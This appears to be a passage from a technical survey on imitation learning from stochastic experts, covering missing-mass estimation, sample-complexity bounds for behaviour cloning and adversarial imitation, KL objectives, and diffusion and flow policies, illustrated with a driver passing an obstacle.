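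Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can get the missing mass right in proportion, so that it distinguishes 1% from 0.5%, for every distribution, however large the sample. They construct two distributions that, with a small but fixed probability, yield the same sample even though their missing masses are in a ratio of 7 to 5. This applies the two-driver argument to an amount of probability instead of a single action. The Good-Turing estimate does get the proportion right when there are many rare outcomes whose probabilities fall off slowly, roughly as a power law, but the driver has only one rare action and is far from meeting that condition.

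Counting the missing actions is harder than estimating their total probability. If 1% of the probability is unaccounted for, it could belong to one action or to a thousand with a probability of 0.001% each. The chance of seeing none of them in 100 encounters is 37% either way. *Estimating the number of classes* (2007) shows that a valid upper confidence limit on the number of kinds must sometimes be infinite, though useful lower limits exist.

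Predicting far ahead is also difficult. The Good-Toulmin estimator uses the same counts to predict how many new actions a further m encounters will bring. For each r, it multiplies the number of actions seen r times by $(m/n)^r$, then adds the result if r is odd and subtracts it if r is even. For the farm track, it predicts one new action in the next 100 encounters and about 36 quadrillion in the next 200, because passing on the left occurred 55 times and contributes $2^{55}$, which is far larger than the other terms. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this instability to the weights, which amplify small changes in the counts, and suggest that long-range predictions need extra assumptions.

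### What more demonstrations can and can't recover

Rare actions eventually appear in the demonstrations. If an expert has 20 possible actions in a state and takes each at least 1% of the time, about 600 visits give a 95% chance of seeing them all. Unless the recording is faulty, every observed action is one the expert takes, so the observed set may be incomplete but won't contain extra actions. A learner may not need the complete set to match the expert's value, since an action taken once in a hundred visits has little effect on average reward. But finding the full support, meaning every action the expert sometimes takes, requires enough visits for the rare ones to appear.

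No number of demonstrations helps with states the driver never enters. Suppose this driver never has two wheels on the verge. An imitator that steers slightly wrong may end up there and have to act. The probability of a recorded run depends only on what the driver does in the states that run visits, so every policy for the verge fits the record equally well. Rajaraman and colleagues make this point about maximum likelihood, which cannot choose between policies that differ only in states missing from the data. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) note in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* that a cloner that drifts into such a state has therefore had no way to learn how to recover.

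Missing mass doesn't reveal this gap, because it weights each state by how often the expert visits it. A state the expert never enters adds nothing to the total, so the missing mass can fall to zero while the learner has no information about the verge.

Finite data also can't show that an action is impossible. One sighting refutes the claim that the driver never stops, but a run of encounters without a stop only lowers the upper limit on the probability of stopping, 3/n. Getting that limit down to one in a million takes three million encounters, and it never reaches zero. Unlimited data would show which actions are possible, so the support is identifiable in any state the driver keeps returning to. If the driver has finitely many actions, the learner will eventually have seen every action the driver might take there, but it can't tell when that has happened.

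An imitator still has to give unseen actions some probability, even if it is zero. Zero means infinite log loss if the action ever occurs. The oldest remedy is Laplace's rule of adding one to every count. For the record with 61 lefts, 39 rights and no stops, it gives

$$\hat\pi(\text{stop}) = \frac{0+1}{100+3} \approx 0.0097$$

which is remarkably close to the driver's true 0.01. But the rule would give the same answer for a driver who never stops. And if "accelerate into the obstacle" is on the list of possible actions, it gets nearly 1% too. The figure comes from the length of the list and the number of encounters. Mourtada shows that the rule is close to the best available for log loss when nothing else is known about the expert, so it is a good way to predict a driver. As a way to decide what an imitator may do, it is a poor one, because it puts every listed action in the support.

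The opposite policy is to take only actions that the driver has taken in the same state. Such an imitator never leaves the driver's support, at least in states that the record covers, but it may lose the stop. Whether that is a loss depends on why the driver stopped. (To treat an unseen action as one the driver would refuse to take is a further step, and it needs assumptions about the driver's goals.)

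*Random Expert Distillation* (2019) presents an imitation method that estimates which combinations of state and action belong to the expert's support, then trains the learner by reinforcement learning with a reward for staying close to them. The paper notes that this is difficult with stochastic experts, whose support may be the whole space of states and actions. If a driver has even a small chance of pressing any pedal at any time, the support rules out none of those actions.

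It is often more useful to ask which actions the driver takes at least, say, 1% of the time, because the learner can answer that from data. If the driver never stops in 299 encounters, the learner can say with 95% confidence that the driver stops less than 1% of the time, but not that the driver would never stop.

### Assumptions that separate the two drivers

The two-driver argument holds only if both drivers are possible. Restricting the policy class lets the learner rule one out in advance. The most drastic restriction is determinism, and a milder one is a minimum probability for any action the driver ever takes. If the learner knows that this driver takes each action either never or at least 10% of the time, 29 encounters without a stop are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the driver never stops.

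Another restriction lets the learner pool its observations. Suppose there are 30 similar obstacles, with ten encounters at each. At any one obstacle, there is a 90% chance of seeing no stop. If the learner assumes that the driver treats all the obstacles alike, it can use all 300 encounters together, and the chance of seeing no stop falls to 5%. The learner needs a similar assumption for the verge. Unless the policy class links behaviour there to behaviour on the road, the imitator's choice on the verge is arbitrary.

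For numerical actions, the assumption may be about the shape of the distribution. If steering angles follow a normal curve, we can estimate its centre and width from ordinary encounters, then use them to calculate the probability of a violent swerve that nobody has recorded. Mossel and Ohannessian show that such parametric assumptions can make the missing mass learnable where it otherwise isn't.

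However, we cannot use the record to check the part of the assumption that matters most. A driver's steering may fit a normal distribution perfectly every day until a wasp gets into the car and the driver swerves. Before that, nothing in the data distinguishes this driver from one who would never swerve.

### Experts who report their probabilities

It also helps if the expert can say how likely each action was. Few people can, but a language model teaching another model computes these probabilities anyway. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, work out how much a student gains from them. In their setting, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities from n samples, and its error is the total variation distance averaged over inputs. The last column of the table gives an example with 100 states, 25 actions and 250,000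 samples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the teacher provides with each sample | Worst-case error | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action only | $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n}$ | 0.1 |
| The action and its probability | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n$ | 0.01 |
| The action and the probabilities of all actions | $\lvert S\rvert/n$ | 0.0004 |

Suppose each recorded action of the driver at the obstacle came with its true probability. After one pass on each side, the learner has seen 0.60 and 0.39. These add up to 0.99, so it can infer that exactly 1% is missing, although it has never seen a stop and can't tell what the missing action is. For the driver who never stops, the probabilities would be 0.606 and 0.394, which add up to 1, so no other action is possible. Two encounters can therefore settle whether an action is missing, while 299 encounters without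 the probabilities could settle it only with 95% confidence. If the driver reported all the probabilities each time, one encounter would be enough.

The obvious way to use the reported probabilities, weighting each sample's log loss by them, biases the student even with unlimited data. Zhao and Zhu prove that the student's probabilities converge to values proportional to the squares of the teacher's. For the driver, that means 0.70, 0.30 and 0.0002 instead of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, so the student gives stopping almost no probability. Penalising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's log probabilities avoids the bias.

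Not every teacher provides this much information. Zhao and Zhu observed in 2023 that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 returned only the text, while an earlier one for GPT-3 also returned the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) it had generated. With an open model such as GPT-2, anyone could see the probability of every possible next token. Standard language models give every token in their vocabulary some probability above zero, so even a student that sees the full distribution needs a threshold below which it treats a token as one the teacher wouldn't write.

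Zhao and Zhu note that human experts may have no defined probability to report. A driver can estimate how often they stop, but the estimate may be wrong, and the formulas above assume exact values.

Reports also cover only the states where someone collects them. In all three of Zhao and Zhu's settings, the student's behaviour on inputs it has never seen remains arbitrary. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a related limit for online imitation, even when the expert reports its full action distribution whenever the learner asks. In their worst case, asking the expert is no better than watching it, because one wrong action sends the learner to a dead end where it can learn nothing more about the expert. A teacher model is easier to question than a driver, because a developer can give it any prompt directly without first having to reach a particular situation.

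## Copying how often the expert takes each action

A learner can't get the driver's exact frequencies from a finite record, but it may not need them if its only goal is to match the driver's reward. Its success then depends on how much reward it loses through errors in its policy. The learner's shortfall is the expert's value minus the learner's value, J(π\*) − J(π̂).

### What a small error at every step can cost

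Suppose a learner's policy is at total variation distance ε from the expert's, averaged over the steps of a run and the states the expert visits. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the shortfall is then at most H²ε. (It can never exceed H, the largest possible total reward.)

The square arises because the learner can diverge from the expert at any of H steps and can then lose up to H over the rest of the run. Suppose the two start a run together and, whenever they are in the same state, choose the same action as often as their policies allow, which is with probability 1 minus the total variation distance in that state. The chance that they diverge at a given step is then at most ε on average, so the shortfall is at most H × ε × H.

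This bound is of little use for a stochastic expert, because ε shrinks slowly. Even in a single state, the total variation error of estimated frequencies falls only as √(|A|/N), for |A| actions and N demonstrations. Suppose a driver meets 20 obstacles on a road and treats each like the earlier one. After 100 demonstrations, a learner that copies the recorded frequencies at each obstacle has an average error of about 0.043. The bound on its shortfall is then 400 × 0.043, or about 17, when the whole run can earn only 20. Reducing the bound to 1 takes about 30,000 demonstrations, whereas one demonstration is enough if the driver is known to be deterministic.

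These figures are values of the bound, and the learner's actual shortfall on this road is much smaller. They therefore don't show that randomness makes an expert vastly harder to match.

### Playing the recorded frequencies

Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a simple learner called MIMIC-EMP. In any state that the demonstrations visited at the current time step, it chooses each action as often as the expert did there. In any other state it chooses uniformly at random. They prove that its shortfall, averaged over all the records the expert might have produced, is at most

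$$\frac{|S|\,H^2 \ln N}{N}$$

The bound no longer depends on the number of actions, and it falls almost as fast as 1/N. With 10 states, 3 actions, 20 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, it is about 0.46. A bound derived through total variation would be about 7, leaving out constants.

The proof never shows that the learner's frequencies are close to the expert's. It compares MIMIC-EMP with the expert through two imaginary policies:

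1. Give every combination of state and time step its own endless list of actions. The expert fills each list in advance with independent draws from its distribution for that state. During the demonstrations, whenever the expert reaches a state, it takes the next unused action on the list. The resulting records have exactly the same probabilities as ordinary ones.
2. Define a "first-action" policy that always takes the first action on the list in states the demonstrations visited, and chooses uniformly elsewhere. On average over records, it earns the same as MIMIC-EMP. The order of a list carries no information, so its first action is as good as a random pick from the recorded ones, and a run uses each list at most once.
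3. Define an "oracle" policy that takes the first action on every list, including lists that the record never revealed. On average it earns exactly what the expert earns, because the first entry on a list is simply a draw from the expert's distribution.
4. The first-action and oracle policies behave identically until a run enters a state that the demonstrations missed. The average shortfall is therefore at most H times the probability that the oracle policy enters such a state.
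5. That probability is at most |S|H ln(N)/N on average. The oracle policy tends to go where the expert goes, and the demonstrations seldom miss a state that the expert often visits.

All of the average shortfall thus comes from unseen states, so it is another form of the missing mass from the previous section. On the road with 20 obstacles, every run passes every obstacle, so a single demonstration leaves no state unseen and MIMIC-EMP's average shortfall is exactly zero.

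Rajaraman and colleagues also show that no learner can do much better in general. Every learner has an average shortfall of order |S|H²/N on some problem with a deterministic expert. Measured by average shortfall, a stochastic expert is therefore barely harder to match than a deterministic one.

### Zero on average, 0.049 in a typical record

In a problem with one state and one decision, suppose the expert goes left 60% of the time. Going left earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the expert's value is 0.6. The learner has 100 samples of the expert's choices and goes left as often as the expert did in them. Its value equals that recorded frequency, which varies from one set of samples to another but is 0.6 on average, so the learner's average shortfall is zero.

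Any single record will be off, though. The standard deviation of the recorded frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

About 18% of records contain 55 lefts or fewer, and a learner trained on one of these falls short of the expert by at least 0.05. Other records contain more lefts than expected, and learners trained on them beat the expert by chance. Averaged over all possible records, the gains exactly cancel the losses. Reducing the typical deviation to a tenth of its size takes 100 times as many samples.

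Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on how someone uses the learner. A firm that trains thousands of imitators on separate records and cares about their total reward can rely on the average. Someone who trains one imitator on one record gets a single draw from this distribution and, because the reward is hidden, can't tell whether that draw was lucky.

This gap does not arise when the expert is deterministic. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the shortfall then shrinks as 1/N, both on average and for nearly every record.

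Foster and colleagues also argue that even the fast average is "an artifact of the tabular setting", meaning problems with so few states and actions that a learner can keep a separate count for each. The average shortfall of zero above depends on the recorded frequency being an unbiased estimate, so that its errors average to zero. Learners that choose from a restricted class of policies usually lose this property. Suppose the class contains two policies, one that goes left 60% of the time, like the expert, and one that goes left 50% of the time. Maximum likelihood picks the 50% policy whenever 100 samples contain 55 lefts or fewer, so the average shortfall is 0.018. With 10,000 samples and a 59% policy in place of the 50% one, the average shortfall is 0.0015, about a twelfth as large. A 1/N rate would have made it a hundredth as large.

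In this toy problem the learner could ignore the class and choose actions at the recorded frequencies. A neural network that learns from camera images can't, because it rarely sees the same image twice and so has no frequencies to copy. Foster and colleagues present their view as a belief and have not proved that every large class loses the fast average. They do prove that the slow rate is unavoidable for one learner trained on one record.

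### Log loss and the variance of the expert

Their positive result covers behaviour cloning with log loss over any finite class Π that contains the expert's policy. It has two parts. The first concerns prediction: with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

This bound does not depend on the number of actions or the length of the run, and it holds however random the expert is. With 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the distance is below 0.02 with 95% confidence.

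The other part turns this distance into reward. Let R be the largest total reward a run can earn. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall is at most 4R times the squared distance, so it falls as 1/N. For a stochastic expert, the answer depends on how much is at stake in the expert's random choices. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward the expert can expect from state s onwards if it takes action a now and then carries on as usual, and V(s) for the average of Q over the expert's own choice of action. The variance of the expert is

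$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\big(Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t)\big)^2\right]$$

Up to constant factors, the shortfall of log-loss cloning is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; \frac{R \,\log N \,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

In the one-state problem, Q is 1 for going left and 0 otherwise, and V is 0.6, so σ² = 0.24. Then √(0.24/100) ≈ 0.049, the value found above.

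The same driver's variance can be large or zero, depending on the hidden reward. For the driver at a single obstacle, the table gives √(σ²/N), the typical deviation in value of a learner that plays the recorded frequencies.

| Hidden reward for left, right, stop | σ² | Deviation, 100 samples | Deviation, 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.0099 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
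| 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |

When all three actions are equally valuable, as they are for the indifferent driver on an empty road, the learner can get their frequencies badly wrong without losing any reward. The square-root term then vanishes, and the bound falls nearly as fast as it does for a deterministic expert. The expert's randomness slows learning only when it affects the expert's reward.

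Randomness can make an expert harder to imitate even when the variance is zero. The three optimal experts in the experiment described at the start all had zero variance, but the more random ones were harder to imitate from few demonstrations. The theory allows for this because the 1/N term remains. A likely reason is that a more random expert's runs spread over more states, so a small set of demonstrations misses more of them.

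Nor can the learner calculate σ², since it never sees the reward. It can't tell from the record whether it is in the first row of the table or the last. Foster and colleagues also prove that some reward will always expose a difference: for any imitator and any expert, there is a reward that makes the shortfall at least R/6 times their squared Hellinger distance. (That reward may depend on the whole history of the run.)

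### Why the square root can't be avoided

To prove that no method escapes the slow rate, Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which the expert does little except flip a biased coin. In its simplest version:

1. Each run begins at a fork with roads A and B, and the choice fixes the road for all H steps. One possible expert takes A with probability 1/2 + Δ, and the other takes it with probability 1/2 − Δ.
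2. There are two possible rewards. Either every step on A earns 1 and B earns nothing, or the reverse.
3. N demonstrations amount to N flips of the coin. Telling the two experts apart takes about 1/Δ² flips, so if Δ is a small multiple of 1/√N, the learner can't do it reliably.
4. For at least one of the experts, the learner is then likely to take A with a frequency that is off by about Δ. If its frequency is too low, it loses when A pays, and if too high, it loses when B pays. Either way, one of the two rewards turns the error into a shortfall of about ΔH, which is of order H/√N.

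For at least one combination of expert and reward, a shortfall of this size occurs with probability at least 1/8. Online learning doesn't help. A learner that returns to the fork and asks the expert what to do gets one more flip of the same coin, and no other state reveals anything about the coin's bias. (An expert that could report its probabilities would settle the matter with a single answer, but here it names only an action.)

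Foster and colleagues show that this difficulty extends beyond contrived problems. It is general in settings like text generation, where the state is everything written so far. For any expert and any reward in such a setting, once N is large enough, there is a second expert so similar to the first that no offline method can do well on both if the reward may also be reversed. With probability at least 1/4, the method's shortfall in the worst of these cases is of order √(σ²/N).

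The same rate appears when the learner rounds continuous actions, such as steering angles, to a grid. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a lower bound for stochastic experts that is the sum of two terms, one of order H/√N and one of order H times the rounding error. More demonstrations shrink only the first term.

### Long runs

Now suppose the reward is dense, meaning that each step can earn up to 1 and a run of H steps can earn up to H. For a fixed policy class, keeping the shortfall below a fixed amount, such as 1, requires on the order of H demonstrations if the expert is deterministic and can require on the order of H² if the expert is stochastic.

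At the start of a 100-step trip, the driver takes the coast road with probability 0.6 and the inland road otherwise. The driver earns 1 per step on the coast road and nothing on the inland road. After 100 demonstrations, the observed frequency is typically off by 0.049, which changes the expected total reward by 4.9. Reducing that difference to 1 takes 2,400 demonstrations. For a trip ten times as long, it takes 240,000, because the same error in the frequency changes the total by ten times as much.

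A driver who instead chooses afresh at every step, taking the good lane with probability 0.6 and earning 1 each time, earns the same average of 60 over 100 steps. But if the learner knows that the driver uses one policy throughout, 100 demonstrations give it 10,000 choices to learn from, and its average total reward typically differs from the driver's by only 0.49. About 24 demonstrations are enough for a typical difference of 1, and a trip ten times as long needs about 240. Foster and colleagues prove more generally that if no single action changes the expert's expected future reward by more than a fixed amount, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to H, even for a stochastic expert. The quadratic growth arises when a few random choices determine much of the total reward.

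(If the goal is a shortfall of 1% of the total reward, the length of the trip drops out. The coast-road driver needs 2,400 demonstrations for a short trip or a long one.)

The order-H result for deterministic experts avoids the compounding errors suggested by the H²ε bound. Foster and colleagues measure the probability that the learner and the expert would disagree anywhere in a run, and show that it is the same whether the states come from the expert's runs or the learner's. The learner loses no reward on a run without disagreement and at most R on any other run.

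This argument fails for a stochastic expert, because it can choose different actions in the same situation. On the road with 20 obstacles, two runs by the same driver match at every obstacle less than once in 600,000 times. The proof for stochastic experts therefore has to use distributions over runs, which is where the variance enters.

Rajaraman and colleagues' bound contains H² even for deterministic experts, because they let the expert follow an unrelated rule at each time step. The learner then has H rules to learn, so in Foster and colleagues' terms, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, which accounts for the extra factor. Most neural networks use the same parameters at every step, so the bound without that factor is usually the relevant one.

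Foster and colleagues tested how horizon affects imitation on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps and rewards scaled so that the expert's total stayed the same. Longer runs didn't make the imitators noticeably worse. These experiments support only the deterministic half of the theory, because the experts always took their most likely or average action while their demonstrations were being recorded. In a third task, a small language model learned to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the strings get longer. The size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, also grew.

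### What the guarantees assume

All of Foster and colleagues' results above assume realizability. Without it, training with log loss may produce a poor policy even with unlimited data. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, cite a 2025 result by Rohatgi and colleagues that ordinary next-token training can end up with a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is about H times that of the best policy in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues have a method that replaces the factor of H with a constant, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

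The guarantees also compare the learner with the expert who gave the demonstrations, including that expert's mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that the number of demonstrations needed to compete with a version of the expert who makes fewer mistakes can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

### Searching over rewards instead of policies

Cloning has to pick out one policy from all those in its class, and there may be very many of them. Adversarial imitation takes another route. The learner can act in the environment, but it can't question the expert and doesn't see the reward. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse a version that repeats four steps:

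1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Choose a reward function, from a class of plausible ones, under which the expert's demonstrations score better than the learner's own runs so far.
3. Update a model of how the environment responds to actions.
4. Plan a new policy that does well under that reward in that model.

The final learner picks one of the resulting policies at random for each run. If its runs score about the same as the expert's under every plausible reward, and the true reward is one of these, then the learner does about as well as the expert under the true reward.

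The number of demonstrations needed now depends on the number of plausible rewards |𝓡| instead of the number of plausible policies |Π|. Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions and the driver's frequencies at each could be any of ten distributions, which makes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. If there are only ten plausible rewards, log|Π| is 1,000 times log|𝓡|, and the bound on demonstrations shrinks accordingly. With a single plausible reward, the learner needs no demonstrations because the problem has become ordinary reinforcement learning.

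Li and colleagues compare how many demonstrations each approach needs for a shortfall of ε, with total reward scaled to at most 1. The table leaves out constants and logarithms of ε.

| Expert | Environment | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log\|Π\| / ε | log\|𝓡\| / ε |
| Deterministic | Random | log\|Π\| / ε | σ² log\|𝓡\| / ε² |
| Stochastic | Either | σ² log\|Π\| / ε² | σ² log\|𝓡\| / ε² |

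In the middle row, cloning has the advantage when the policy class is simple. If a driver always takes the same bridge, one demonstration shows a cloner what to do there, no matter how unpredictable the traffic is. Adversarial imitation compares the results of whole runs, so it also has to average out the variation in traffic.

The two columns use different variances. For cloning, σ² is the variance in total reward caused by the expert's own choices, under the true reward. For adversarial imitation, it is the variance in total reward from all causes, under whichever plausible reward makes it largest. Cloning therefore gets its fast rate when the driver is indifferent between actions, but the bound for adversarial imitation stays slow if those actions would differ in value under some plausible reward.

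Acting in the environment doesn't remove the square root either. Li and colleagues prove that any method, online or offline, needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations in the worst case. They repeat Foster and colleagues' description of the fast average as specific to small tables. They also report that the other analyses they compared agree that the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε for deterministic experts and 1/ε² for stochastic ones.

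Their experiments gave each method 64 demonstrations of three simulated robots:

| Robot | Expert's reward | Cloning | Li and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 5,816 |

The Humanoid result is striking, and the best rival adversarial method scored only 2,014 there. But cloning had only the 64 demonstrations, while the adversarial methods could also practise in the simulator. That is a good reason to prefer adversarial methods where practice is easy and safe, though practice may not be an option for a car on a public road.

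### When it helps to ask the expert

The lower bounds show that questioning the expert doesn't help in every problem, but it can help a great deal in some. DAgger, a standard online method, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and retrains on the answers. When the expert is deterministic and has a separate rule for each time step, Foster and colleagues show that DAgger replaces R in the bound with the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. If a run can earn 100 and one mistake loses at most 1, the bound improves roughly a hundredfold. The bound does not improve in Rajaraman and colleagues' dead-end case from the previous section.

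An expert's randomness can also be complicated but unimportant. Foster and colleagues give an example with two steps. At the first step there are, say, 1,000 possible actions, and the expert picks at random from a secret half of them. Those actions lead to a good state, where every action earns 1. The other actions lead to a bad state, where one of two buttons earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The expert knows which button is right but never has to press it, because it never reaches the bad state.

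An online learner can match the expert's reward without learning which 500 actions the expert uses. It picks its first action at random, lands in the bad state about half the time, and asks the expert which button to press there. Seven runs give it a better than 99% chance of reaching the bad state at least once. Once it has the expert's answer, it earns 1 every time.

An offline learner never sees the bad state, so it can't learn the button and has to avoid that state by learning the secret half. Foster and colleagues prove that learning the secret half takes a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of actions.

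A learner can also do worse by asking the expert about its own choices than by watching the expert. Liu and colleagues study a student model that learns from a teacher model, and score the student by how plausible its responses are under the teacher. If the teacher's full distribution is available at every step, the best achievable rate is the same whether the student trains on its own responses or the teacher's. If only the probability of the action taken is available, the student may need far more data when it trains on its own responses, in the worst case by a factor nearly proportional to the number of actions. It can generate hundreds of bad answers and learn that each is unlikely without learning what the teacher would have written, which the teacher's own responses show directly.

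Foster and colleagues' offline lower bound for the two-step example applies only to learners whose final policy must belong to the class, which here means choosing evenly among some set of 500 actions. They expect a more complicated example to extend the result to other learners, but in this example the bound does not hold without the restriction. After a single demonstration, MIMIC-EMP repeats the one first action it has seen. That action always leads to the good state, so MIMIC-EMP earns exactly as much as the expert, even though its choice of first action is at a total variation distance of 0.998 from the expert's.

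## Choosing a model that can represent several different actions

The guarantees for log loss assume that the learner's model can express the expert's policy. A table of frequencies always can, but many models used in practice can't. For example, robots and cars often use a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a single number, such as a steering angle. Engineers train it by minimising the squared difference between its output and the expert's action. The network therefore gives only one action for each image, even when the expert might take several different ones.

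### Steering between left and right

Write −1 for steering left round the obstacle, +1 for steering right, and 0 for driving straight into it. Leave out the driver's one stop, so that the record has 60 passes on the left and 39 on the right. If the network outputs x, its average squared error is

$$\frac{60}{99}(x+1)^2 + \frac{39}{99}(x-1)^2 = (x+0.21)^2 + 0.955$$

The error is smallest at x = −0.21, the average of the recorded actions. That course hits the obstacle, but its error is only 0.955. The driver went left 60 times, yet always going left has an error of 1.58. More data doesn't help, because it only brings the network closer to the average.

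Predicting a bell curve instead of a single number doesn't help much either. Fitting the curve by maximum likelihood gives a mean of −0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.98. If the obstacle blocks every course between −0.5 and +0.5, about 38% of the steering angles drawn from that curve end in a crash.

In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. A regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another policy learned only one of them but still succeeded 85% of the time, so omitting one of the expert's actions did little harm on this task.

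### Covering every action or settling on one

Whether an inadequate model blends or drops actions depends partly on the training objective. The usual way to describe the difference is with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is not symmetric. With p for the expert's probabilities and q for the learner's, the two directions are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

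With unlimited data, minimising log loss is the same as minimising forward KL. Forward KL becomes infinite if the learner gives zero probability to anything the expert does, so the learner has to cover every action the expert takes. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the learner does something the expert never does.

A driver might pass on the left with probability 0.6, pass on the right with probability 0.4, and never go straight on. If the learner's model can have only one peak, it must make going straight on at least as likely as one of the two sides. It therefore cannot represent the driver's policy, which has a peak on each side.

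| Policy (left, straight on, right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | infinite |
| (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.51 |
| (0, 0, 1) | infinite | 0.92 |

The first policy has the lowest forward KL this model can achieve, but it drives into the obstacle one time in five. The policy with the lowest reverse KL always goes left. This is safe, but the policy never passes on the right, so it has no alternative if a lorry blocks the left side.

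If the model could express the driver's policy, both divergences would be zero at that policy, and the choice between them would matter much less. Reverse KL is also harder to use with ordinary demonstrations because it requires the expert's probability for whatever action the learner proposes, which a record of a human driver doesn't contain.

### When the model class leaves the expert out

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misspecification error, which occurs when the learner can't represent the expert's behavior, from errors due to imperfect training and limited data. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes misspecification error. It can arise because a car's sensors differ from a driver's eyes, or because a robot's body can't make a human movement.

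With enough demonstrations, a learner can still do nearly as well as its model class allows. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a method whose shortfall is at most proportional to the distance between the expert and the closest policy in the class, plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data. But the method compares every pair of policies in the class, which is impossible for neural networks. They also cite a lower bound for learners that practise in the environment. In the worst case, the number of trials needed to get close to the best policy grows exponentially with the length of the run, even if the expert will tell the learner how good any action is.

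A weaker requirement on the policy class avoids this worst case. The class doesn't have to contain the expert's policy, but whenever some action would improve on the learner's current policy, it must contain a policy that captures most of that improvement. Suppose a robot car can't steer sharply enough to pass on the right. If both sides are equally good, it loses nothing by passing on the left. If passing on the right is better, it loses the difference between the two. Under this condition, the part of the shortfall due to misspecification grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square.

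### Models with more than one peak

The other remedy is a richer model. A mixture policy outputs several bell curves and a weight for each, so two narrow curves at −1 and +1 would describe the driver well. The designer has to choose how many curves to allow.

A discretised policy divides the range of actions into bins and predicts a probability for each. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a version called Behavior Transformers, which groups the recorded actions into clusters, predicts a cluster, and then adds a fine correction. Implicit behavioural cloning instead learns a score for each possible action and searches for the best-scoring one. Its early results helped make the case for richer models. On an insertion task with a 1 mm tolerance, it succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for squared-error regression.

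Diffusion policies became the most influential of these approaches after Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy in 2023. They work as follows:

1. During training, take a recorded action and add a random amount of noise to it.
2. Train a network to recover the original action, or equivalently the noise, from the noisy version and the camera image. The training objective is squared error.
3. To choose an action, start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

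Squared error still produces averages, but now over the actions that could have led to a particular noisy value. Suppose the noisy value is +0.5 and the driver goes left 60% of the time. If the value is nearly all noise, little can be inferred from it about the original action, and the best guess is −0.15. If it contains little noise, the original action was almost certainly +1. A run of the policy therefore begins near the middle and moves to one side as the noise disappears, and the side can depend on the starting noise.

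To represent several separate actions, the network must react sharply to small differences in its random input. Suppose a policy steers around an obstacle by turning a random number from a standard bell curve into a steering angle, going left for low numbers and right for high ones. If the angle changes continuously with the number, some numbers must lead to the obstacle. To keep crashes below 1%, the steering must move from −0.5 to +0.5 while the random number changes by only about 0.026. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth map of this kind can't give substantial probability to many widely separated actions. In their simulations, a flow policy (a close relative of a diffusion policy) succeeded in at least 99% of runs on tasks with two or four routes. On two tasks with 16 routes, it found nearly all the routes but succeeded less than half the time because many runs fell between them.

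### What made diffusion policies successful

Many researchers credited the success of diffusion policies to their ability to represent several actions. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this on 28 robot benchmarks. They gave regression policies the same network designs as flow policies, which earlier comparisons had not done. The flow policies then won by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. (The 1 mm insertion task was also a test of precision.)

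Three further experiments tested directly whether policies were choosing among several actions. In the first, Pan and colleagues drew 64 actions from a flow policy for the same observation and had the robot carry out their average. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, this would have caused the averaging failure. But success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and from 80% to 76% on a task of hanging up a tool.

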